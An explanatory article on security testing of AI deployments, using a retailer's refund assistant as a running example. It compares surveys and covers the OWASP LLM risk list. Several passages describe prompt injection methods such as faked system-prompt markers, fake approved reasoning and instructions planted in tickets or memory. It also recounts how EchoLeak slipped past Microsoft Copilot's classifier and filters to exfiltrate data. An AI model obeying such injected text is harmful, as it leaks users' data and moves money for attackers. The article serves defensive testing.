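# Why organisations test the security of their own AI systems alongside cloud and server infrastructure

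## What a penetration test is and what an AI deployment consists of

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system within an agreed scope and time. The testers then report the weaknesses they have shown to be exploitable. Organisations have long ordered such tests for their websites, networks and servers. Many now also run AI systems, such as customer chat assistants or search tools for internal documents, and these systems hold data and credentials that an attacker would want. Whether an AI system should be tested alongside servers depends on what testers do and what the system consists of.

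### From scope to retest

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, approves companies to test public bodies and critical infrastructure under its CHECK scheme. The NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might".

Under the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), a penetration test starts with a meeting where the testing company and its customer agree on the target system, the relevant attackers, the technologies the system contains and the types of test to run. The people who own the risks attend, along with technical staff who know the boundaries of the organisation's systems.

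Testers need permission before they begin. The PCI Security Standards Council writes the security rules for businesses that handle payment cards. Its *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) describes a document called the rules of engagement, which records when testing may happen and how far testers may go in exploiting what they find, and serves as their authorisation. If a hosting contract requires the provider's approval, the customer must get it before the test begins. Similarly, the British government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* requires government digital teams to get explicit consent from any outside supplier whose software they want to review.

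The customer also decides how much to tell the testers. They get no information in a black-box test, full details of the network and applications in a white-box test, and partial details in a grey-box test. The Council sees little value in black-box tests of card systems, because testers may spend extra time and money finding out what the customer could have told them.

The NCSC sets a minimum for the attack stage of an infrastructure test. Testers map the network, scan for open ports (the numbered channels on which a machine accepts connections), identify the services behind them and look for weaknesses. They exploit what they can, then act as an intruder would: they keep their access, gain higher privileges, move to other machines and copy data out. This last stage often shows how much a weakness matters. For example, a forgotten server with a weak password is a serious problem if a tester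 can use it to reach the payroll.

Afterwards the testers remove the accounts and tools they left behind and write the report. CHECK reports grade each weakness as high, medium, low or informational, and the grade must combine technical severity with the likely damage to this customer and the safeguards already in place. Other firms use other scales. A "severe finding" is a weakness in a tester's top grades, so its meaning depends on that tester's scale. The customer then removes weaknesses or reduces their effect, which is called remediation, and the testers retest to confirm the repair.

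A clean penetration test report shows only that the testers found no way in during the days they had and under the rules they accepted. The *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US standards agency NIST, warns that testing does not give a comprehensive picture of an organisation's security. The PCI Security Standards Council adds that testers who find a flaw in one part of an application may miss the same flaw elsewhere in it.

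Buyers often confuse a penetration test with a vulnerability scan. In a scan, automated tools check each machine for known flaws, usually within minutes, and produce a ranked list of possible weaknesses. A person then verifies some of them. A penetration test is mostly manual and takes days or weeks. The Council expects a scan at least every quarter, and a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change. According to NIST, scanning identifies potential vulnerabilities and penetration testing corroborates them.

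AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system's behaviour as well as its software. It is broader than a penetration test, harder to define and much less standardised. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from military war games, where a red team thought like the enemy to expose weak plans, through simulated break-ins in cybersecurity, to language models, the text-generating programs behind chat assistants. Testers of language models write prompts meant to draw out harmful, biased or misleading answers. A red team might well report that a chatbot insults customers, which a penetration tester would not count as a break-in. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the term should include security again, since attackers can hack a model like any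 other software.

Red teamers usually express results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, caution that the rate applies to one session and may differ in the next. It also depends on the prompts, so testing a banking chatbot with questions unrelated to banking can give a misleading measure of its security.

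### A retailer's support assistant, layer by layer

An AI deployment consists of a model and the instructions, data sources, tools, credentials, application code and hosting that put it to work. For example, a retailer might have a customer-support assistant that reads tickets, searches company documents and can issue refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the assistant finds the returns policy, looks up the order, refunds £30 and sends a reply. The assistant is an agent, which is an AI system that chooses its own steps and acts through tools.

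The central component is the model, which takes in text and produces text. The retailer rents it from a provider and accesses it over the internet. On its own, the model cannot look up an order or pay anyone.

Before each conversation, the application sends the model a system prompt, which *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) defines as instructions that a language model receives in advance to guide its behaviour. The retailer's system prompt might tell the assistant to be polite, to follow the returns policy and never to refund more than £100. The refund limit is only a written instruction to the model, and no other control enforces it.

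The deployment also includes retrieved data and memory. The application searches policies, order records and old tickets, and adds the relevant passages to the text that the model reads. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Memory is information the assistant stores from one conversation to use in another, such as a customer's preference for store credit. People outside the organisation write some of this material, including the tickets, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is called indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page that the model reads.

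Tools are functions that the application lets the model call. This assistant has tools for looking up orders, sending email and issuing refunds. To issue a refund, the model writes a request with an order number and an amount, and ordinary code carries it out.

Each tool acts through an account, called its identity, which has its own credentials and permissions in the retailer's other systems. Suppose the refund tool's account can refund only the customer who wrote the ticket, up to £100. An attacker who deceives the assistant would then gain very little. If the retailer had instead given the assistant the finance team's account to save time, the same deception could cost far more. Limiting what a system can reach or do, so that a successful attack causes little harm, is called containment.

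Application code connects these parts. It receives the ticket, assembles the text for the model, checks the answer, calls the tools and keeps the logs.

The code depends on cloud services such as databases, document storage, a search index and a store for passwords and keys. The retailer's assistant is a cloud-native application, which means it is built from small services, containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run) and programming interfaces. Such applications run on rented cloud infrastructure and change often.

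The lowest layer is server infrastructure, which means the machines, operating systems, networks and directory services on which an organisation's software runs. A directory service is the central record of user accounts and their rights. The retailer keeps its order database on rented virtual machines, and the assistant's order tool accesses that database. The attack surface, all the points at which an attacker can reach or influence a system, thus extends from the public ticket form down to the staff directory.

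Renting the model splits control over these layers between customer and provider. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, assigns duties for several arrangements in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), including the retailer's, in which a company builds its own application on a provider's managed AI platform. Under the usual rule for servers, given in Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a customer who rents machines still looks after the operating systems, while a customer who rents a platform leaves them to the provider. For the retailer, the duties divide roughly as follows.

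| Layer | The retailer controls | Suppliers control |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model to rent, and whether to adapt it | Training and built-in safeguards |
| Standing instructions | Its own text | Built-in safety instructions |
| Retrieved data and memory | The documents, who may read them, what to keep | Encryption and the rented search service |
| Tools | Which tools exist and what limits they have | The calling mechanism, if the retailer rents an agent platform |
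| Identity | Accounts and permissions | The underlying login system |
| Application code | Design, checks and filters | Development kits |
| Cloud services | Settings and access rights | The services and the hardware |
| Servers | Operating systems and network rules on rented machines | Physical machines |

Microsoft tells its cloud customers that they are always responsible for their data, accounts and access management, whichever services they rent. The retailer's other duties depend on the service. If it had bought a finished assistant, the vendor would be responsible for the standing instructions and most of the code. Microsoft recommends that organisations start with a finished assistant because it leaves them less to secure.

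CoSAI analyses a case similar to the retailer's, in which a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for isolating its customers from one another, and the application developer for the input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could read. Our retailer wrote its own application, so it is both the developer and the deploying organisation. The division of responsibility is less clear in practice. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, yet its own matrix lists retrieved documents on a managed platform as "shared".

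### What "testing the AI system" can mean

Suppose an attacker writes a ticket to get a refund for an order that never existed, and the retailer hires a firm to "test the AI system" against such tricks. The firm could reasonably do any of three jobs.

The retailer could test the model by sending hostile text directly to it and counting how often the model complies. The retailer did not train the model and cannot fix it directly, so the results would mainly help the retailer choose a provider and decide how many safeguards to build around the model.

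It could test the application by submitting the hostile text as a ticket, with the instructions, filters, documents and tools all in place, and checking whether any money moves. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an open guide for practitioners, advises testers to send attacks through the system's own interface so that its filters apply, and to use the same model version, prompts and permissions as in production.

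The retailer could instead test the whole stack. The testers would also send forged requests to the refund service, bypassing the model, then look for the service's password in the container settings and try to get from there into the order database. Even this test may exclude the provider's infrastructure. The PCI Security Standards Council notes that the scope may leave out infrastructure that a third party supplies, and the retailer cannot authorise an attack on machines it does not own.

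One component can pass its test while another fails. The model may follow the instructions in a hostile ticket and request a refund, which the refund service rejects because no such order exists. Or the model may refuse every hostile ticket while anyone on the office network can call the refund service without a password.

Published definitions do little to clarify what a buyer's test will cover. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* limits AI red teaming to a model's behaviour, decisions and outputs, and leaves networks, software and infrastructure to traditional testing. The OWASP AI Exchange uses both a narrow and a wide definition on the same page. It describes AI security testing as checking whether a model withstands attacks, and leaves conventional penetration testing to other guides. Further down, it says a penetration test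 of an agent should cover the model's reasoning, its tools, the infrastructure and the messages between agents. It also says testers should state which layers they covered and report the gaps as findings. That list of layers is more useful to a buyer than the name of the service.

### Tests of AI and tests by AI

"AI pentesting" is ambiguous in a second way, because some people use it for tests of an AI system and others for tests that an AI system carries out. Penetration testing by AI agents is called agentic penetration testing, whatever the target. The retailer would be doing this if it let an agent probe its order servers, even if nobody tested the support assistant. A human tester who types hostile tickets into the assistant is testing an AI system.

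A single test can also use AI as both the tool and the target. Lempinen and colleagues built an automated test in which one language model helps to attack another, and a language model judges whether the attack worked.

The research literature also mixes the two senses. Srivastava and colleagues open their review with ransomware and other attacks on organisations' networks, and present AI as the solution to slow manual red teaming. They then define success by how often prompts get an AI application to break its rules. The distinction matters for any claim about what organisations do, because a survey that finds more companies buying "AI pentesting" is not evidence that they test their AI systems unless those systems were the target.

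## What organisations say they prioritise and what they test

In March 2026 Synack, an American company that sells penetration tests, published a survey on how large companies test their systems. Omdia, a technology research firm, questioned 200 security leaders and practitioners at American companies with at least 1,000 employees. Synack's *The 68% Security Coverage Gap* (2026) lists cloud-native applications, AI systems and cloud infrastructure among the assets that early adopters prioritise.

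These early adopters are companies that use agentic penetration testing, so the list shows where they send AI agents, not what they test overall. A bank might point agents at its new chat assistant because little can go wrong there, and keep its human testers for the payment servers. Another company might have people attack its assistant every month but not appear in the results because it uses no agents. Synack's public pages include no percentages for the three kinds of asset, so AI systems may have come a close second, or only a few respondents may have named them.

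Most of the published results are about the testing method. Synack's *The New Standard* covers how far respondents trust AI agents, how accurate the agents must be and whether a person should supervise them. Synack's press release *95% of Enterprises Prioritize Pentesting* (2026) reports that 87% of organisations have moved beyond evaluating the method, but that group includes companies that are only planning to use it.

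The survey's headline contrast is that 95% of organisations rank penetration testing as a priority, but the same organisations test an average of 32% of their attack surface a year. About a third of them test 20% or less. The 95% figure is for "a top priority" in the press release and for the milder "top or high priority" in Synack's longer account, *Why the Future of Pentesting Needs Humans and Agentic AI Working Together*.

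The 32% is an average of respondents' own estimates, and a security leader who doesn't know about the marketing team's chatbot will leave it out of the total. A low share can also be sensible, since a company may test its payroll system and skip low-risk systems. The figure covers all types of system, so it doesn't show how many AI systems organisations tested.

Synack has an interest in both numbers, including the 32%, because it sells tests and gains when buyers care a great deal about testing but do little of it. The article that reports the gap also offers Synack's own testing agent as a way to close it, and the reseller Carahsoft lists Synack's *The 2026 State of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) as a "Solutions Brief". The numbers may still be accurate, but they need checking against surveys with other sponsors and other questions.

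### How worried organisations are

The consulting firm PwC, which sells security services, surveyed 3,934 business and technology executives from 71 countries between May and July 2026 for its *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026). Half of the security leaders surveyed put attacks on AI systems among their biggest gaps in preparedness. Cloud threats followed at 40%, breaches at suppliers and other third parties at 34%, and ransomware at 33%.

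Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, explains that respondents picked their top five gaps, so half of them left attacks on AI systems out of their five. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, reported the much stronger result that 52% called such attacks the biggest gap, but that number appears to come from a separate PwC question about attacks that use AI. A year earlier, in PwC's *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights*, cloud threats led the list at 33%, but PwC had then asked for a top three. Attacks on AI systems now rank first, but the change in method makes it impossible to say how much the worry grew.

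Pentera (2026), which sells automated attack software, found far less concern about AI systems. In December 2025 it asked 300 senior executives at American companies with 3,000 or more employees which three attack surfaces concerned them most. About 18% chose their AI systems, while around half chose each of identity and access controls, cloud infrastructure, web-facing systems and programming interfaces.

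The two results are compatible. PwC asked how prepared companies were and Pentera asked what concerned them, and a company can be well prepared for password theft and still worry about it most. Pentera also allowed fewer choices and ran its survey about six months earlier.

Survey questions that are easier to agree with, such as whether a new technology is worrying, produce higher percentages. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. But respondents seem to have been asked whether each risk had increased or decreased, in which case the 87% said only that this risk had increased, not that it had grown fastest. The Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 92% of security professionals are concerned about the impact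 of AI agents.

Two surveys that touched on AI-written code got different results because they asked different questions, and people will tick a worry on a list that they would not put first. Cobalt, another seller of penetration tests, surveyed 150 senior security leaders for a report it released in January 2026. According to Cobalt's *Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap*, 53% had concerns about insecure code from AI tools. The security practitioners Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu asked more than 300 security professionals what worried them most about their AI assets. Zeltser (2026) writes in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* that almost nobody named AI-generated code.

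### Budgets and plans

Spending is a better sign of priority than worry, provided the money goes to protecting AI systems. In PwC's survey, 84% of security and finance leaders expect a larger security budget, and 58% of security leaders rank AI among their top budget priorities. However, much of that AI is software for defending other systems, since security leaders' first uses for it are detecting threats, fraud and phishing. A better measure is the narrower question of what shapes respondents' spending, to which 45% answered securing AI and autonomous agents, slightly fewer than the 46% who chose defence against attacks that use AI.

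PwC's respondents also ranked the work they plan to do on AI. According to Muncaster, the top three items were responsible governance (42%), platform hardening (38%) and supply chain security (35%). Testing was not a separate item in the top three, though it may form part of any of them.

Nearly all the executives Pentera surveyed said that securing AI would raise their security spending in 2026. Only 1% had a separate budget for it, and 78% paid for it out of application, cloud or general security budgets. Another 21% expected to create a separate one within a year. Shared budgets may partly explain why some companies test AI systems alongside everything else, because the same manager pays for both and can add an AI system to a test they have already ordered.

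Half of the leaders Cobalt surveyed named securing the adoption of AI as a strategic focus, and 41% said the most important change they could make was to include AI in their regular testing. Another 37% said a need for AI-specific expertise might lead them to change testing firms. These answers describe priorities and intentions rather than completed tests, and Cobalt has a commercial interest in them because it sells such tests.

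### How many organisations test their AI systems

Pentera, Cobalt and the World Economic Forum also asked what organisations do in practice, as did the British government's technology department, DSIT, in its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026).

| Survey | Who is behind it | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | A non-profit body, with the consulting firm Accenture | 804 executives, academics and public officials, among others, in 92 countries | 64% have a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment |
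| Pentera | A seller of automated attack software | 300 senior executives at US companies with 3,000 or more employees | 52% direct penetration testers at their AI systems |
| Cobalt | A seller of penetration tests | 150 senior security leaders | About a third regularly assess the security of their AI deployments |
| DSIT | The British government | 2,112 UK businesses of all sizes | 24% of those using, adopting or considering AI have security practices for it |

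Pentera's figure is the most useful, because the same executives said what else they test. Between 67% and 77% said they test each of the older targets, including cloud infrastructure, web-facing systems, identity controls, and internal networks and servers. AI systems came near the bottom at 52%, ahead only of industrial equipment and connected devices. So about half of these large companies list AI as a testing target along with their servers.

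Only about 20% of the executives put internal networks and servers among their top three concerns, yet around 70% have them tested. Pentera attributes this to companies testing both the likely points of entry and the systems an intruder could reach from there. Habit is probably another reason.

The 52% is still a rough number, because an executive could truthfully choose "AI ecosystem" after testing one chatbot out of forty. In answer to another question, 68% said their offensive security programmes test for prompt injection or similar manipulation of models, which is more than the 52% who direct penetration testers at AI systems. In-house red teams might account for the difference. The most common "AI-related" scenario, at 72%, was phishing and impersonation with AI-generated material, which mainly tests the staff who receive it.

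Some executives gave contradictory answers to the questionnaire, which took about eight minutes on average. Three-quarters said they protect AI with existing security tools, and a third said they have no technical controls for AI. Those shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% of the executives must have chosen both.

Cobalt's figure may be lower because it covers only "regular" testing. A company that tested its assistant once, before launch, could be included in Pentera's half and not in Cobalt's third. But Cobalt had only 150 respondents, so its result could be several points out in either direction. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, surveyed more than 500 security professionals. Its *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) similarly describes adversarial testing as "uneven".

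The World Economic Forum sells no tests, although its partner Accenture sells security services. In its survey, 64% of respondents said they assess the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier, the sharpest change in any of these surveys. This includes 40% who review the tools periodically and 24% who do so once. But the survey asked only whether organisations "have a process in place to assess the security of AI tools". A retailer whose purchasing department collects a security certificate from the model provider could answer yes even if nobody had tried to attack the system. So at most 64% of these respondents test AI before deployment, and the true share is probably well below that. The sample also includes academics and civil society, as AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* notes, so it is not a sample of companies alone.

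DSIT's survey is the only one of the four designed to represent a whole country's businesses, and most British businesses are very small. It found that 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had any security practice for managing AI risks, or about 7% of all businesses. Some were only considering AI and had nothing to secure yet, which lowers the 24%, but a business with only a written policy would count as having a practice.

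DSIT also found that only 13% of businesses had carried out any penetration testing in the previous twelve months, so the typical British firm tests neither its servers nor its AI. Synack's 95% came from security staff at large companies, and most businesses have no such staff.

Records of what companies did are better evidence than answers to questionnaires. HackerOne has some of these records because it runs programmes in which companies pay outside researchers for the security flaws they report. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* (2025) counts 1,121 programmes "with AI in Scope or with a Valid AI Report" in the year to June 2025, an increase of 270%. HackerOne's press release said that all 1,121 had included AI in scope, but the report's figure could also include programmes where a researcher reported a flaw in a chatbot the company had not listed as in scope.

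HackerOne's *Securing AI in the age of autonomy* (2025) mentions 1,950 enterprise programmes. If the two counts cover the same customers, 57% of programmes involved AI, which is close to Pentera's 52%. However, the counts may cover different customers, and companies that invite strangers to attack their systems are keener on testing than most. The wording of a question is still unlikely to explain growth of 270%. Many more companies exposed AI systems to outside researchers, or at least received valid reports about them. The growth rate doesn't measure how thoroughly researchers tested those systems, because these programmes are open invitations with no agreed list of tests.

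SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, found that 61% of practitioners use AI in red team work, up from 33% in 2025. This prominent figure does not belong in this comparison because it covers testing with AI, and the systems being tested may be ordinary servers.

### What holds testing back

Many companies do not know which AI systems they have, so their security teams cannot test them all. In Pentera's survey, 67% of executives had limited or no visibility, and none claimed full visibility. The other 33% rated their visibility as good but still expected staff to be using AI tools without approval.

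Pentera also asked each executive for the two biggest barriers to securing AI. Half named a lack of in-house expertise, 48% named poor visibility and 36% named a lack of dedicated tools. Methods for testing AI were still unclear, according to 30%. Only 17% named the budget, but these companies spend about $300,000 a year on penetration testing, and a small firm would probably answer differently.

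Most companies protect their AI systems with security tools they already own. In Pentera's survey, 75% use existing tools and 11% have tools made specifically for AI, while 64% are considering AI-specific tools. Zeltser and Yu's respondents also used general-purpose security tools and processes most often, followed by features built into AI and cloud services, controls they had built themselves, and finally AI-specific products. This finding is better supported than most because the two surveys agree.

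According to Zeltser, dedicated controls are rarest for the layer that connects a model to its tools, the data that flows through an agent as it works, and the credentials the agent uses. Respondents most often named the data and the credentials as their greatest worry. In the retailer's support assistant, these are the text of customers' tickets and the account that issues refunds.

It is also often unclear who should order a test. In Zeltser and Yu's survey, the chief information security officer or a central security team was mainly accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One respondent in eight said accountability was shared with no main owner, and another one in eight said nobody had settled it. In Pentera's survey, shared responsibility was the most common answer, at 56%.

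### The reasons organisations give

None of these surveys asked directly why a company tests its AI systems together with its cloud and servers. Respondents did give reasons for securing AI, and for testing in general:

- Leaks of sensitive data come up most often. More than 85% of Cobalt's respondents named disclosure of sensitive information as a fear about AI. In the World Economic Forum's survey 34% chose data leaks as their leading concern about generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier, while the share most worried about attackers' growing abilities fell from 47% to 29%.
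- Keeping ahead of threats and vulnerabilities was a high priority for 76% of Cobalt's respondents.
- Regulatory requirements, such as the American health privacy law HIPAA, were critical for 63% of them. That answer was about security in general.
- Insurers have begun to ask. In Pentera's survey 44% of executives said that their insurer requires proof of penetration testing of AI systems.
- Securing AI and autonomous agents shapes spending for 45% of PwC's respondents, as against 51% for data protection and trust.

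Past break-ins are a weaker reason to test AI systems. Among the companies in Pentera's survey that reported a compromise in the previous two years, 18% said it affected their AI systems, compared with 47% for internal networks and servers and about 60% each for web-facing systems and for laptops and other staff devices. Companies with limited visibility may have missed some attacks on AI, and only 18% of those surveyed had deployed AI across the whole organisation, so attackers had less of it to reach. Even so, these figures give a company with money for only one test good reason to spend it on the older systems.

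## The case for treating AI systems as a new kind of target

Some specialists think that ordinary security tests look for the wrong things in an AI system. In its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), Cobalt advises companies to "treat AI and LLM [large language model] pentesting as a distinct discipline". It reasons that AI applications have the flaws of conventional software and some new ones, so a company that adds AI to its existing web tests "misses the attack surface entirely".

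"Entirely" is too strong even on Cobalt's own account, since a web test would still find the conventional flaws. Cobalt also reports that 32% of the findings from its AI tests were high risk, compared with 12% for all other targets. That suggests AI systems are weak, but the weaknesses could be of familiar kinds. The argument for a separate discipline depends on whether AI systems also fail in ways that a server or web test would not cover, and the main candidate is prompt injection.

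### Instructions and data in one stream

Well-written software keeps instructions separate from data. When a customer types a name into the retailer's order search, the code sends the database a fixed command and, separately, the name to look up. If the customer types a database command instead, the database treats it as a name to look up. Programmers sometimes forget this separation, which lets an attacker run commands through the search box. Web testers routinely check for this flaw, called SQL injection, and programmers know how to fix it.

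A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. When a support ticket arrives, the application joins the system prompt, the returns policy, the order record and the ticket into one long text. The model breaks this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts what should come next. Labels mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority. But the model learned that priority from examples, and no code enforces it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that a model treats everything in its prompt as a potential instruction.

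Filtering is also harder than for a database, because hostile and legitimate instructions can both be ordinary English sentences. The retailer wants the assistant to act on "Please refund my kettle", even though that instruction comes from an outsider.

In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model. A customer of the retailer might send a message posing as a new head-office policy that raises the refund limit. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a competition to break AI agents, describes three common methods. Some attackers imitate the markers around a system prompt so that their text looks like a new set of rules. Others write a passage that resembles the model's private reasoning, in which the request has already been approved. Still others pretend that a new session has begun and the old rules no longer apply. These methods work because the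 model cannot check who wrote a passage.

In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves instructions where the model will read them later. Suppose the retailer's assistant searches old tickets for similar cases. An attacker files a complaint about a cracked kettle and includes instructions for the assistant. A week later, another customer reports a cracked kettle, and the application retrieves the attacker's ticket. The instructions are now part of an innocent customer's conversation, and a filter on what that customer types would not detect them.

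### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

If a model has no tools, a successful injection produces a bad answer, which may embarrass the retailer or mislead a customer. An agent can do more damage because it acts on what it reads. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays bills. Normally it fetches the bill, extracts the details, verifies the account, starts the transfer and confirms the payment. Instructions hidden in the bill can add steps to this sequence and gradually redirect it towards the attacker's account.

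An attack may also stop halfway. A test that records only whether money was transferred would count that as a failure, even though the agent had already taken several wrong steps. Zhu and Yang built an automated attacker that measures how far each attempt gets and uses this to improve the next ones. In a simulated workplace that used the messaging program Slack, its attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best existing automatic method.

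An injected refund looks normal to all of the retailer's systems except the model. The refund service receives a properly formed request from an account that has the right to issue refunds. A web tester would send the service requests that are malformed, lack a password or come from the wrong account, and the service might correctly reject them all. The injected request has none of those faults. The problem is that the assistant should not have sent it, and a tester can discover that only by trying to prompt the assistant to send such a request.

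### The OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organisation. Testers have long used its list of the main risks to web applications as a checklist, and its generative AI project keeps a separate list for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the risks in order. The examples below apply each risk to the retailer's assistant.

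| Rank | Risk | What it could mean for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | The assistant follows instructions that an attacker put in a ticket |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The assistant gives one customer's address to another |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The refund tool can refund anyone, for any amount |
| 4 | Supply chain | A code library or adapted model arrives already tampered with |
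| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker plants a false returns policy among the documents |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Someone floods the assistant with long requests and runs up the bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | The assistant invents a guarantee |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | The assistant reveals its standing instructions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search index returns passages that the customer has no right to read |
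| 10 | Improper output handling | The application displays an answer without checking it, and code in the answer runs in an employee's browser |

Several of these closely resemble problems in ordinary software, such as the tampered library and the unchecked output. Others, such as leaks through retrieval, depend on how an AI deployment handles text. To build a search index, the retailer copies text out of its contracts, policies and order records. The copies lose the original systems' rules about who can read what unless the application reapplies them at every search. If it doesn't, a customer who asks about kettles could receive a passage from the supplier's contract without anyone having attacked the system.

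Poisoning corrupts what the assistant reads or remembers. If an attacker gets the assistant to store a false note that a certain customer never needs a receipt, the note will return in later conversations. A tester who starts a fresh session for each attempt would miss this. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new edition of the OWASP list widened the prompt injection entry to include attacks that persist in memory and attacks that cross between media such as text and images.

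Excessive agency means a system has more tools, wider permissions or more freedom to act than its job requires. The assistant described earlier, which uses the finance team's account, is an example. The security firm ReversingLabs notes that excessive agency moved from sixth place in 2025 to third in 2026, and companies have been giving their assistants more to do.

Revealed instructions could help attackers, even if they may seem harmless by comparison. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) reports that attackers increasingly map a system's logic, its tools and the limits of its safeguards before they try anything. A system prompt that names every tool and states the refund limit would save them much of that work. The internet company Akamai published the paper alongside a promotion for its own AI firewall.

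OWASP also has a separate top ten for agents, which its language model list cross-references. According to an unofficial guide, *OWASP GenAI Security*, that list includes memory poisoning, privilege escalation, cascading failures and the abuse of trust between agents. The last of these could affect the retailer if its support assistant sent summaries to a second agent in the warehouse. An attacker could not write to the warehouse agent directly, but an instruction hidden in a ticket might survive into the summary, and the warehouse agent might accept it because it came from the support assistant.

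OWASP's rankings are mostly expert opinion. According to Invicti, the list is still based mainly on a community vote, although OWASP compared the vote with a collection of real incidents for the first time. The two did not always match. Prompt injection ranked first for the third time running, even though Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded incidents. The number may be low because victims do not notice injections, or because criminals still have easier ways to steal. The list is therefore more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting which attacks will happen.

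### EchoLeak, from email to fix

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. The method became known as EchoLeak. Copilot can read the emails and files that its user can read, which makes it both useful and an attractive target.

In Reddy and Gujral's reconstruction of the attack, an outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email with no malware in it. When the employee later asks Copilot about something internal, such as a project, Copilot's search retrieves the email along with the company's own files. The email contains instructions telling Copilot to take the most sensitive details from the material it is working with and put them into the web address of an image. When the answer appears on screen, the program automatically requests the image, which sends the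 details to the attacker's server. The employee doesn't click on anything and sees at most a broken image.

Microsoft had defences at several points, and the attack got past each of them:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injections. The researchers phrased the instructions as a business request to the human reader, and the classifier let them through.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
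- A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites. One of Microsoft's own Teams services was on the approved list and would fetch outside addresses on request, so the researchers sent the data through that.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft made initial repairs in the spring, and in May it installed a fix on its own servers, so customers did not need to act. It published an advisory on 11 June 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips such links and embedded images from outside content, and that the patches reportedly let organisations restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These changes closed the route, but they did not enable the model to reliably distinguish an outsider's text from its user's.

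Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that extracted real data from an AI product in use. Because researchers carried it out as a demonstration, it shows that such theft was possible but not how often criminals attempt it.

EchoLeak was also only partly an AI failure. Reddy and Gujral match the attack's steps to OWASP's lists of both web and language model risks, and an ordinary web tester might well have found the Teams service that fetched outside addresses. But that tester would have had little reason to expect company secrets in those addresses, because a prompt-injected model put them there. The case therefore supports adding AI expertise to a security test more than running a separate AI test.

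### Two public competitions

EchoLeak was one attack on one product. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, has run two public competitions that give a better idea of how often injections work.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the first competition, which ran for about four weeks in March and April 2025. Its sponsors included the British government's AI Security Institute and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, without knowing which model they faced. In one scenario, a contestant had to get an AI medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Automated judges scored the attempts, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

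Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. They got every model to produce every type of harmful behaviour they were assigned. Attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when contestants addressed the agent directly, and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material that the agent read. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, at 4.2% against 36.8%. Testers who only type hostile messages into the retailer's chat window could therefore miss the more dangerous kind of attack.

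Gray Swan then chose 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single try got the model to break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten tries the rate was close to 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the percentages are success rates for a well-prepared attacker, not a typical one.

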